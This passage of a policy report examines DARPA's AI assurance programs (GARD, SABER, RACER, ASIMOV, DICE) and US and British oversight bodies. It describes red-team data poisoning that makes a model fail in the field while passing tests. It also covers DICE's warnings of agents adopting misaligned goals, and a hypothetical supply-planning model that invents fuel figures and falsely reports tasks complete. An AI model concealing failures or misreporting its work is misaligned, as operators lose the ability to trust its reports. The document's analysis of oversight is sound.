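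This was a good handover by the standards of the "valley of death" between research and adoption. The same engineers kept working on Armory, and a new office had a reason to pay them. But the timing was partly luck, because the department created that office for its own purposes while GARD was still running.

### SABER takes the attacks into the field

In March 2025 DARPA announced a follow-up, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). Earlier researchers had mostly tested attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. An enemy would have to cope with weather, glare, moving vehicles and locked computers. DARPA's *SABER* concludes that the security risks of military AI in operations "remain largely unknown".

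SABER is building an AI red team, a group of experts who attack a system as an enemy would. They can combine physical objects, hacking, electronic warfare and attacks on the AI model itself. DARPA's broad agency announcement, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), gives the example of an attacker who breaks into a store of training data and alters it so that the model performs badly in one environment but still does well on test ranges. Ordinary tests would not reveal the fault, just as they did not reveal the coin agent's wrong goal.

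The program has two nine-month exercises, one against a self-driving ground vehicle and the other against a drone. Each has four experiments. Bastian (2025), the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, presented its main measure in slides for prospective bidders:

R = 1 ÷ (θ_P *P* + θ_T *T* + θ_C *C*)

*R* is the red team's effectiveness. For the ground vehicle, *P* is average speed under attack divided by normal speed. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, each adjusted to a common scale, and the three θs are weights that add up to 1. The goal for the last experiment is to raise *R* 40 percent above its starting value.

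The table shows how *R* would change in an invented example with equal weights.

| Attack | *P* | *T* | *C* | *R* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 | |
| Slows the vehicle twice as much | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.4 | +20% |
| Takes half the time and money | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.0 | +50% |

The red team could therefore beat its goal without slowing the vehicle further. That would be progress, since an enemy is more likely to use an attack that is quick and cheap. But *R* measures the attackers' improvement, and a test office deciding whether to accept the vehicle would care more about *P* and whether the vehicle hit anything.

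The formula also seems wrong for the drone. Bastian's slides list the drone's mission failure rate as the numerator of *P* and its success rate as the denominator, so a stronger attack would raise *P* and lower *R*. Using the success rate under attack as the numerator would fix this.

The program was slow to start. Proposals were due in May 2025, but BAE Systems' $3.9 million contract dates from February 1, 2026, according to an award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of planning before the exercises. If the program started when BAE's contract did, the ground vehicle exercise would run until about February 2027 and the whole program until January 2028.

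A government team will then compile the red team's methods and lessons for others to use. DOT&E, Cyber Command and the National Security Agency are among SABER's partners and are possible recipients. But Bastian also warned in the slides that no organization in the department had proper guidelines for certifying or using AI red teams, or a suitable place for them to practice. Even if SABER delivers an excellent toolkit, the department might have nobody trained or authorized to use it.

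Two other choices limit what the recipients will get. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that improving defenses is outside the program's scope, although the red team will share its findings with the vehicle's developers. The program is classified Secret, and its researchers need DARPA's approval to publish.

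### A robot vehicle is easier to sell than a test

DARPA's Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER) program began in 2021 and developed software that drives vehicles off-road without GPS or a prepared map. On January 14, 2026, DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) announced that the program was ending and its technology was ready for transition.

Military users had been trying the technology for some time. In October 2025, Army engineers used a heavy RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. In an exercise the next month, soldiers sent smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. DARPA (2024) had reported that Army and Marine Corps programs of record were "closely tracking" the work.

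Companies are now selling what RACER's researchers learned. Overland AI, which grew out of a University of Washington laboratory in the program, supplied an Army engineer brigade with software and field support under contract (Defence Blog, *Overland AI showcases drone-ready combat vehicle*). It also sent two vehicles to a 2026 exercise with American troops in Morocco (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise*). The Defense Department planned a joint demonstration of unmanned ground vehicles for October 2026 (Harper, 2026, *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*).

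None of this amounts to a large order. In its January announcement, DARPA named no program of record that had adopted the software, and it urged private equity firms to invest. But Overland AI has a customer, which gives it a reason to fix faults and keep its engineers.

A benchmark rarely has such a customer. An officer who watches a robot clear a minefield can see why the Army should buy one. But the most valuable result of a safety test is often bad news, which delays the purchase and embarrasses the people who paid for the test. The benefit is an accident that doesn't happen, which nobody can point to afterward. Demand for a test therefore usually has to come from a rule, such as a contract clause that makes the developer run it or a test office's policy of not accepting a system without it. ASIMOV's benchmarks will need a rule like this even if the test community likes them.

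RACER also shows why a single round of testing isn't enough. One prospective SABER bidder assumed that the red team would attack a RACER vehicle, and DARPA did not correct this in its answer. If the bidder was right, DARPA declared the technology ready for transition 18 days before the date of BAE's contract to help attack it. RACER's manager, Stuart Young, says that retraining the software for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks. Every retraining gives an enemy another chance to corrupt the data, so the vehicle could need a new test before SABER's nine-month exercise is over.

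### The case for letting programs end

Fixed terms make it easier to stop work that has failed. When a DARPA program ends, its work stops unless someone makes a case for a new program, whereas a permanent office has employees whose jobs depend on the old approach. This matters in AI assurance, where researchers still don't know which methods will work.

Ending a program also lets someone new question its results. In 2024 Turek said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defenses. A year later Bastian, who had a different program to build, stressed that nobody knew how AI attacks would work on a battlefield, and that researchers had focused too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data and communications around it. Both could be right, but the head of a permanent GARD office would have had less reason to point out what GARD's kind of research had left out.

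### The costs for work on risk

DARPA loses some institutional knowledge between programs. If GARD ended with fiscal year 2024, as planned, BAE's SABER contract is dated 16 months later. Contractors retain some of that knowledge. Two Six's engineers stayed with Armory, and Kitware has now worked on XAI, ITM, ASIMOV, AIQ and SABER. This is probably the best continuity DARPA has in the field, but the knowledge belongs to companies that want more contracts and so have little reason to publicize what went wrong in earlier ones.

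Benchmarks also become outdated. Suppose a testbed contains 50 attacks and a defense stops 90 percent of them. Three years later, researchers have invented another 50, of which the defense stops 40 percent. Its success rate against all 100 attacks is now 65 percent, but it still scores 90 percent on the testbed if nobody has updated it.

The biggest problem is that nobody at DARPA keeps watch after a program ends. A research team can warn in its final report that a vehicle is vulnerable when the sun is low, but it then has no duty to find out whether the Army changed the vehicle, whether the change worked, or whether a new sensor brought the fault back. This is a minor problem for most inventions because disappointed users will complain, but users may not notice a hidden fault until an enemy exploits it.

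### What open-source release and new programs can repair

Releasing tools as open source does the most to keep them from being lost. Anyone can still study ART and extend it, for example by adding newly discovered attacks, whatever DARPA does next. Draper wanted GARD's knowledge to reach developers so that they could build defenses into their systems from the start. Publication also helps attackers, but much of the underlying research was already public.

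Code released for free still needs someone to maintain it. Armory had a maintainer because the CDAO wanted a version for its own testing, but a benchmark without a sponsor could be out of date within a year or two. Open release also can't do much to preserve the secret parts of SABER, which may include the attacks that testers most need to know about.

A new program can update old methods. SABER's field exercises should reveal problems that a virtual testbed could not. GAO's finding about sustained interest suggests that a series of programs is more likely to transition than a single one. Bastian also wants the red team's methods to outlast the program, with software that recommends which attacks to try on a new system.

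Each DARPA program covers only the risks its manager chose. SABER leaves out generative AI, so it won't test the commercial language models that the department wants to field within 30 days of release. AI Forge may cover some of what SABER omits, though its projects are even shorter.

Neither remedy makes anyone responsible for a system already in use. If the Army retrains a robot vehicle for new terrain in 2029, about a year after DARPA's program ends, somebody will have to decide whether to rerun SABER's attacks, pay for the test and act on the result.

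## Can DARPA advise or oversee the Defense Department on AI risk?

DARPA could warn the Army that a vehicle with a retrained AI system might have a flaw, or offer to study the problem, but its charter gives it no power to order a test of equipment that a military service already owns.

### What the charter allows

Congress has set out the duties of the operational test office in statute, but not those of DARPA, which come mainly from a directive that the Defense Department can rewrite. The 2013 edition of that directive is the Department of Defense's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)* (2013). Some details may have changed since then, because the department reissued the directive in 2017, and GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)* (2013), lists the 2013 edition as inactive.

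The 2013 charter gives DARPA's director thirteen duties, most of which concern choosing, funding and supervising research. Three of them involve giving advice:

- Guide and assist other parts of the department on projects that DARPA starts or assigns.
- Recommend to the secretary of defense, through the officials in between, which research projects DARPA should take on.
- Keep other parts of the department informed about breakthroughs and the status of DARPA's projects, so that they can put the results to use early.

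All three duties concern DARPA's own research. A program manager who found a dangerous flaw could report it under the third, since a flaw is part of a project's status. But that duty is meant to speed up adoption, and it does not clearly cover a system that the Army changed after the project ended.

DARPA's charter lets its director obtain reports and information needed for the agency's assigned work and write directly to the heads of other defense agencies. Messages to the Army, Navy or Air Force normally go through the civilian secretary of that service. The charter gives DARPA no power to approve a weapon for use, delay it, inspect it in the field or require an answer to a warning. DARPA oversees only its own projects, which it can cut or cancel.

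The charter does not forbid a wider role, however. The thirteenth duty it lists is to do whatever else the secretary or certain other senior officials assign, so a secretary could make DARPA the department's adviser on AI risk with a short memo. A later secretary could cancel the arrangement the same way.

DARPA describes itself as an "independent" research and development agency within the department. It is independent of the Army, Navy and Air Force, which don't choose its projects, but not of the department's leaders. Under the 2013 charter, the secretary selects the director on the recommendation of the officials above DARPA, and the charter doesn't protect a director who contradicts them.

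### What an advisory committee would have meant for ASIMOV

DARPA's charter also lets it use advisory committees for outside advice, with approval from higher up. For ASIMOV, its program on the ethics of autonomous weapons, DARPA announced that it did "not intend to request" such a committee, and cited the department's instruction on federal advisory committees.

That instruction applies the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law on groups with outside members that an agency sets up or uses to obtain collective advice. A committee for ASIMOV would have needed:

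- a written charter, filed with Congress and renewed every two years, stating its purpose and the official it reported to
- members with a fair balance of viewpoints, which might have meant critics of autonomous weapons as well as engineers
- a federal official to approve each agenda and attend each meeting
- advance public notice of meetings, which would be open unless there was a legal reason, such as secrecy, to close them
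- detailed minutes, and records that the public could usually see

The law also calls for safeguards against improper influence by whoever appoints the members.

The law probably did not require DARPA to follow these rules. A contractor runs ASIMOV's ELSI group, and courts have generally not applied the law to panels that a contractor selects and manages. DARPA also planned a Technical Community Panel of people from open-source software and would invite them to at least one program event a year. It expected many of the government's own testers to join, which made the panel less of an outside check.

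The informal arrangement avoids setting up a federal committee, which can take many months of a 24-month program, and advisers may speak more frankly in private. But outsiders can't tell what the advisers said. If the ELSI group objected to counting rain and fog as "ethical difficulty", for example, no public minutes would show it.

A formal committee would not have had much more power. The law makes advice more visible and its sources more balanced, but it doesn't require an agency to follow the advice or, in most cases, to reply to it. A committee for ASIMOV would also have advised only on ASIMOV, so it would have had no reason to comment on a language model that the Navy was buying.

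### ISAT, JASON and the power of a sponsor

DARPA has a longer-lived source of advice in the Information Science and Technology (ISAT) study group, which it established in 1987. Its members, about 30 scientists and engineers from universities and companies, serve limited terms and study where computing research might go next. Their studies help DARPA decide what to fund.

ISAT has looked at harms as well as opportunities. In 2002 DARPA was developing Total Information Awareness, a system for searching huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. An ISAT study that year examined how such searches could protect privacy, for example by revealing data in stages and auditing the people who searched it. These were useful research ideas, but it was Congress that decided whether the government should have the system at all, when it ended the program's funding in 2003 after a public outcry.

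JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists, many of them physicists, who have studied technical questions for the government since 1960. DARPA was its main sponsor for decades, and other agencies paid for JASON studies through DARPA. JASON's members choose their own successors. Around the beginning of 2002, DARPA wanted the group to accept new members DARPA had chosen. JASON refused, and DARPA ended its sponsorship.

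DARPA had an arguable case, because a group that picks its own members can become inward-looking, and a sponsor that needs advice on computing may reasonably object to paying for more physicists. But a sponsor that can choose the members can also choose people who are likely to agree with it.

JASON survived because the Pentagon research office above DARPA took over the contract later in 2002. In a January 2017 report on AI, the group warned that office that deep learning was weak in qualities military engineers depend on, such as reliability and verifiable behavior. This was the kind of advice a department needs on AI risk, and it came from a group that DARPA had dropped. The Pentagon ended its own contract with JASON in 2019, for reasons with no evident connection to the AI report, and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons took over as sponsor.

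DARPA had no power to rewrite JASON's findings, but it could stop paying for them. JASON was protected because other agencies also wanted its advice. If DARPA became the department's AI risk adviser, it would be in a weaker position than JASON, because it is part of the department and could not look for another sponsor.

None of these bodies has a standing duty to warn the secretary of defense about AI. ISAT advises DARPA, the ELSI group advises one program, and AI Forge's two boards support the council that picks its projects. JASON advises whichever agency commissions a study.

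### Who holds the powers that DARPA lacks?

Several other bodies have some of the authority that DARPA would need. The table gives their position in late 2026.

| Body | Answers to | Main power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Secretary of defense | Refuse approval to develop or field a weapon | The president has ordered new rules |
| Operational test office (DOT&E) | Secretary, with reports to Congress | Judge whether a weapon works in realistic conditions | Much smaller than in early 2025 |
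| Science, Technology and Innovation Board | Secretary | Recommend | Formed in early 2026 from two older boards |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Secretary, with one report to Congress | Draft policy on advanced AI | Expires at the end of 2027 |
| Super Intelligence Force | President | Coordinate AI policy across the government | Announced in October 2026 |

The review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, which the department first issued in 2012, is the closest thing to a veto. The directive's 2023 version is in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, as *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The review covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such a weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the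 vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists the weapons exempt from the review, including supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when a military need is urgent. According to a summary by AGORA, Congress has since required the secretary to report any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. This requirement is a useful check, but Congress may learn of a waiver only after the department has granted it.

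A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. It is unclear whether the department has issued the new version.

Analysts also disagree about what the directive should cover. CSIS argues that the software linking sensors to weapons, which can select targets and decide when to strike, is itself a weapon system. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors a more limited update. The choice could affect whether the directive continues to omit AI tools that only recommend targets.

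### A smaller test office

DOT&E has the strongest legal independence of these bodies, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its authorized civilian posts cut from 126 to 30. He also ended its contractor support within seven days. Defense News reports that the number of posts had risen to 45 by that September.

The office also oversees fewer weapons programs, down from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some left its oversight list for ordinary reasons, such as finishing their tests. The number of programs per civilian post still rose from about 2.1 to 3.8, though this is a rough measure that leaves out military staff and contractors.

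The reorganization eliminated the directorate responsible for emerging technologies, although the office gained new units for cyber and space. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active programs on the "middle tier" pathway, which is outside its formal mandate. An AI system that reached troops by that route would probably not get an independent operational assessment.

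GAO found no confirmed case in which a system had reached troops with an undetected problem because of the cuts, but such a case would be hard to find with fewer people looking. In November 2025 Hegseth defended taking more risks in buying weapons as a way to lower the risks troops face in operations. He argues that slow purchasing also endangers troops, who may have to fight with worse equipment. That argument can hold for a better radio, but it is weaker for a system whose hidden fault could itself be the operational risk.

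### Boards and committees

In early 2026 the department merged the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board, its main sources of outside technical advice, into the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The new board advises the secretary, a more senior audience than ISAT or the ELSI group has. It could study AI alignment if the department's leaders asked it to, but it can't require them to act.

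Members of such boards have had little job security. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin removed the members of many advisory boards in 2021 during a review, and Hegseth dismissed advisory board members in 2025. Formal rules on balance and records did not prevent either removal. An adviser whose job is to give unwelcome warnings would want a fixed term as well as a charter.

Congress created another forum, the AI Futures Steering Committee, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in that law, many meant to speed adoption. Section 1535 requires the committee to consider systems more advanced than any that exist now, including artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities).

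The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the committee to forecast how AI will develop, study what adversaries might do with it, and write a strategy for its adoption and oversight. The strategy must cover technical limits on misuse and people's ability to override AI. These duties are much closer to standing risk advice than anything in DARPA's charter.

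But the committee is made up of insiders, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the military services and several under secretaries. The law doesn't name DARPA or reserve any seats for outside experts, though the secretary can add representatives of the department's "innovation centers" and other organizations. Senior officials can turn advice into policy quickly, but they also lead the organizations that want the systems, which makes it harder for them to say a system isn't ready.

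The committee also has little time. The law required the secretary to establish it by April 1, 2026, and its authority ends on December 31, 2027. A quarterly schedule guarantees about seven meetings in that period. Public information does not make clear how often it has met. The report due to Congress by January 31, 2027, will be the first good chance to judge the committee's work, because the department must publish the unclassified part.

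A separate provision creates a team to assess the AI models the department uses. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, the department must assess its major AI systems by 2028, and the team ends by 2030. The team works more directly with AI systems than the steering committee does, but it is also temporary.

The department had already assigned that job to its office for the responsible use of AI in 2022. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that GAO found only three of the office's ten authorized positions filled in February 2026. An office with so few staff may know where the risks are, but it can hardly follow AI projects across a department of this size.

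### The White House takes a larger role

President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

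The Force has more direct access to the president than any adviser inside the Pentagon. But military AI is only part of its work, and its authority depends on the president's continued interest. Public accounts don't describe the Force as having any power to inspect a weapon or stop the department from using one.

The White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), may have more lasting effects on the Pentagon. It requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, which is close to alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system.

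The memorandum doesn't mention DARPA. It assigns the standardization of tests for national security AI to the secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and to the director of national intelligence. The same three officials must write a joint strategy for managing AI risk. Both tasks had a 120-day deadline, which fell on October 3. Agencies must also prioritize research on steerability and controllability. DARPA has a natural role in that research, though the memorandum doesn't assign it a role in deciding how to use the results.

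Another clause makes internal oversight more important. It requires the department to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, because a commander can't rely on software that a supplier might switch off in the middle of a battle. But a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw might then be unable to withdraw the model on its own. Someone in the government would have to understand the warning and agree to act.

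### One official above almost everyone

Much of the department's authority over AI research and testing now leads to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who is also its chief technology officer. The Department of Defense's *Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (USD(R&E))* (2020) sets out the position's powers. Together with the arrangements already described, they give one official the following roles:

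- control of DARPA
- technical advice to the secretary on research, engineering and developmental testing
- approval of developmental test plans for certain major programs
- a vote on whether an autonomous weapon can enter formal development
- a seat on the AI Futures Steering Committee

Under the 2020 directive, the under secretary also sponsored both of the old science boards and received DOT&E's test reports.

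In 2025 the department added its chief AI office to this list. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the office had answered to the deputy secretary, and that some analysts feared the move would bury its work. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, said the change had helped the office work faster. In November 2026 the department renamed the office the "Super Intelligence Office" but left its mission unchanged, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

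There are good reasons to put related work under one leader. DARPA can pass a method to the chief AI office within the same chain of command, which might have made GARD's handover easier. The drawback is that DARPA's warnings go to an official who is also responsible for speeding up adoption. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* describes Hegseth's order that the chief AI office create "AI deployment velocity metrics" and report on them at least monthly. No matching order required a monthly report on failures. If DARPA thought a model was unsafe, it would formally have to go through the official whose results would suffer if the department stopped using that model to reach the secretary.

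### DICE and the problem of judging your own invention

Some critics of a DARPA advisory role would object even if DARPA's director reported directly to the defense secretary. DARPA exists to create new military technology, and an adviser on AI risk might have to recommend against using it. Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE), a program DARPA opened in June 2026, is a good test of this objection.

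DARPA intends DICE to produce groups of AI agents that divide up a mission among themselves and keep working when communications fail or some members are lost. Most current groups depend on a central planner to assign tasks and collect results. The planner becomes a bottleneck as the group grows, and the whole group can fail if an enemy disables the planner.

The Information Processing Techniques Office's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) divides the research among three sets of teams. The first works on coordination, for instance by having agents bid for tasks. The second works on keeping each agent to its role and the user's intent. The third provides simulations to test the results. The first two will build an adaptor that attaches to each agent. The adaptor could read and change an open model's internal activity, but with a closed commercial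 model it might reach only the agent's memory and inputs.

In the announcement, DARPA is frank about the dangers, including "agents going rogue by developing instrumental goals misaligned with mission". An instrumental goal is one that an agent adopts as a means to something else, such as gaining more computing power to finish a task. DARPA also warns that agents can drift from their roles over many exchanges, and that models often invent missing information when they should wait or ask for it.

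One proposed defense is an agreement procedure that works even if some members send false information. In the standard version, a group of *n* agents can tolerate *f* faulty ones if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

A group of 30 agents can tolerate nine failures. Suppose each agent has a 10 percent chance of failing during a mission. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail is about 0.05 percent. But if all 30 run on the same model and a single hidden flaw makes them fail together, the chance is 10 percent, about 200 times higher. DICE allows agents from different suppliers, which should help, although models trained in similar ways may still share flaws.

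DARPA is well suited to working on that problem. Whether commanders should use self-organizing agents at all is a different question, and the announcement already favors their use, calling the change "a profound and necessary departure from the past". The program's ultimate aim is to let US forces observe, decide and act faster than an enemy. A manager who concluded after two years that nobody could control such groups safely would be reporting that the program's central idea had failed.

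The separate testing teams reduce the conflict, and DARPA is used to canceling projects. But the tests compare ways of building the technology. An adviser would also have to consider not building it, or using a slower system with a central planner that people could shut down more easily.

The objection applies more to some of DARPA's work than to the rest. ASIMOV's announcement excluded the development of autonomous weapons, so its managers had less reason to defend any particular weapon. XAI teams published results that made their own systems look bad. The conflict is greatest when one program has to both deliver a new capability and vouch for its safety, as DICE does.

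### What the builders know

The best reply to the objection is that the people who build a system are often the first to know how it fails. DICE's managers could name role drift and invented information because they had studied how groups of agents break down, while an outside board might have worried about "rogue AI" in general. An adviser without that knowledge might approve a dangerous system or waste time on an imaginary fault.

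DARPA research has also informed a major decision about risk. From 1959 the agency ran Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and underground. Before the United States signed the 1963 test ban treaty, which did not cover underground tests, the research helped American officials judge which kinds of ban they could verify. DARPA supplied evidence about what was possible, and the president and the Senate decided whether to accept the treaty.

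Managers also give informal advice. Bastian, for example, used the SABER slides to point out the lack of guidelines for AI red teams. DARPA's partners in the services hear about problems at demonstrations and meetings, and a conversation may change a design faster than a formal report would. Managers who leave can take what they know to companies, universities or other government offices.

Informal advice works best when the listener already wants it. An official who ignores a remark at a meeting doesn't have to explain why, and there may be no record of the remark. Informal advice also depends on particular people, because a service that trusted one manager's judgment may not know the successor.

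Testimony to Congress is more public. DARPA's directors regularly appear before committees, usually to explain the agency's budget and programs, and members can ask them about the dangers of AI. However, the 2013 charter requires DARPA to communicate with Congress through the department's legislative affairs or budget office and stay consistent with the department's legislative program. A director who believed the department was fielding AI agents too soon could say so if asked directly, but the department would normally have to approve the same warning in a prepared statement.

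## How could DARPA research be joined to a standing adviser?

Because DARPA's director can't easily volunteer a warning, someone else may have to turn the agency's findings into advice. The Defense Department could leave DARPA to work alone, put a permanent advisory panel inside it, pair it with a separate standing body, or give such a body its own research money. Britain and the US civilian government have tried some of these arrangements, and a hypothetical case helps to compare them.

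### A finding in month five

Suppose a university has a 12-month Project Venture under AI Forge to study failures that build up over many steps. For this challenge, DARPA wants tools that continuously monitor deployed systems and keep verifiable records, so that operators can trace an error and decide who is accountable for it.

In month five, the team tests a commercial model that the Army already uses to plan supply deliveries. One of the model's tools is a database of fuel stocks, which the researchers make fail 400 times. The model reports the failure 340 times. In the other 60 cases, it fills in a plausible figure and reports the task as complete to the operator. The concealment rate is 15 percent, give or take about 3.5 percentage points.

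The harm to the Army depends on two more numbers:

Hidden errors per day = daily uses × chance that a tool fails × chance that the model conceals the failure

With 2,000 uses a day and a 1 percent failure rate, the Army gets three hidden errors a day, or more than 600 in the seven months before the project ends. At a 0.1 percent failure rate, it gets about two a week. Only the Army knows how often its tools fail. The Army's version of the model may also have different instructions and a different concealment rate, and the researchers don't have clearance to check.

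### DARPA alone

The team would probably tell the program manager first. The steps that GovSignals lists for a Project Venture end with a demonstration to the Governing Council and include no separate route for an urgent warning. A good manager would call the Army anyway, but nobody would have a duty to act. The developer might also hear through AI Forge's company board, but it would need the government's approval to change the Army's version.

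An advantage of this arrangement is that the team could normally publish its test, because AI Forge pays for fundamental research. A hospital using the same model would then learn of the flaw. After month twelve, the paper and the code would remain, but no one would be responsible for checking whether the Army's version had improved.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is modeled on DARPA, shows how quickly such an agency can change direction. Its Safeguarded AI program started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the program first aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

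The method starts with a mathematical model of a system, such as a power grid. People then write a specification, for example a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. An AI searches for a certificate, a mathematical object that shows the system meets the specification. Finding a certificate can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so a small trusted program can check the work of an untrusted AI. People still have to check that the model and the specification are right.

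ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to develop specialized machine learning for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the program's director at the time, said that commercial models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities. He expected to reject every applicant. After a colleague suggested stopping the competition immediately, ARIA canceled it shortly before applications closed and redirected the money to the program's mathematical tools.

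By May 2026 the program had also dropped its focus on gatekeepers because timely international agreement on them looked less likely. It turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Both changes were sensible for a research program, and a permanent body with staff committed to the old plan might have taken much longer to make them. But anyone who had counted on Safeguarded AI to keep promoting gatekeepers lost that support. Ammann also lists maintaining the program's open-source tools after 2027 as an unsolved problem. ARIA should know that problem well, since its incoming chief executive in November 2025 was Kathleen Fisher, who had created HACMS at DARPA.

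### A permanent panel inside DARPA

Suppose DARPA had a panel of eight outside experts on staggered terms, with a small staff, and managers had to tell it about any flaw in a fielded system. The panel would hear about the fuel database within days, and would still have its file on the model after month twelve. It could also compare findings across programs, and might be the first to notice that a SABER attack and an AI Forge experiment had exposed the same weakness.

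However, the panel would usually advise DARPA's director, who has no authority over Army software. The director could write to the secretary of the Army, who could ignore the letter. Without access to Army records, the panel couldn't say whether the model was hiding three errors a day or two a week, which is the first thing an official would ask. DARPA could also decide whether the panel published anything, and could stop funding it, as it did with JASON.

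A panel like this is cheap and would improve DARPA's memory. It would do much less to get the Army to fix the model.

### DARPA paired with a separate body

The United States already has a loose version of this pairing. CAISSI, the civilian testing center formerly called CAISI, helps guide AI Forge. The center's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after a model's release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If one of those companies had built the model, the center could try to repeat the 400 trials on each new version.

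CAISI has the expertise but little power. According to NIST, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations, and coordinates with other agencies, including the Defense Department. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no one in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. In June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI had apparently tested one of them days earlier, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

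In the fuel case, CAISI could confirm the flaw in the commercial model and tell the Pentagon, but it couldn't demand the Army's records or a reply.

CAISI might not be able to publish its model assessments. Transformer reports that the administration stopped the center from releasing them in June, though NIST lists a June 16 assessment of a Chinese model. CAISI still issues general guidance, such as the recommended practices on NIST's news page for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation.

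Outside partners can publish some of the joint work. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. The answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognized a possible misuse. The government chose the subject, and Scale's policy chief said that policy decisions were also the government's to make. DARPA and a standing adviser could divide their work similarly. But this first benchmark came out 20 months after the partnership was announced, and an AI Forge project lasts at most 12 months.

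CAISSI itself has poor continuity. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center gets $10 million a year. Its director lost the job within days in April, and the next one left after a few months. In November it had no permanent head, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Some people thought this could bring the center more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

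Congress could make the center harder to sideline. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would raise the center's funding to $20 million, and that some lawmakers had discussed moving the center to another department, possibly the Department of War. The Army could still ignore the center, since by Transformer's account the bill would mainly let the center continue its present work with more stability.

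A military version of the pairing would need more than CAISI has. The team and its manager would both report the flaw to a permanent office, whose cleared staff would test the Army's version. An official would have to respond, and the office would retest the model after the university's project ended.

### A standing body with its own research money

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does three jobs that the US government divides among several organizations: it evaluates dangers to national security and public safety, works on alignment and control, and informs policymakers about risks. AISI is part of the government's science and technology department. It reports a budget of £66 million a year, with long-term commitments, and has more than 100 technical staff.

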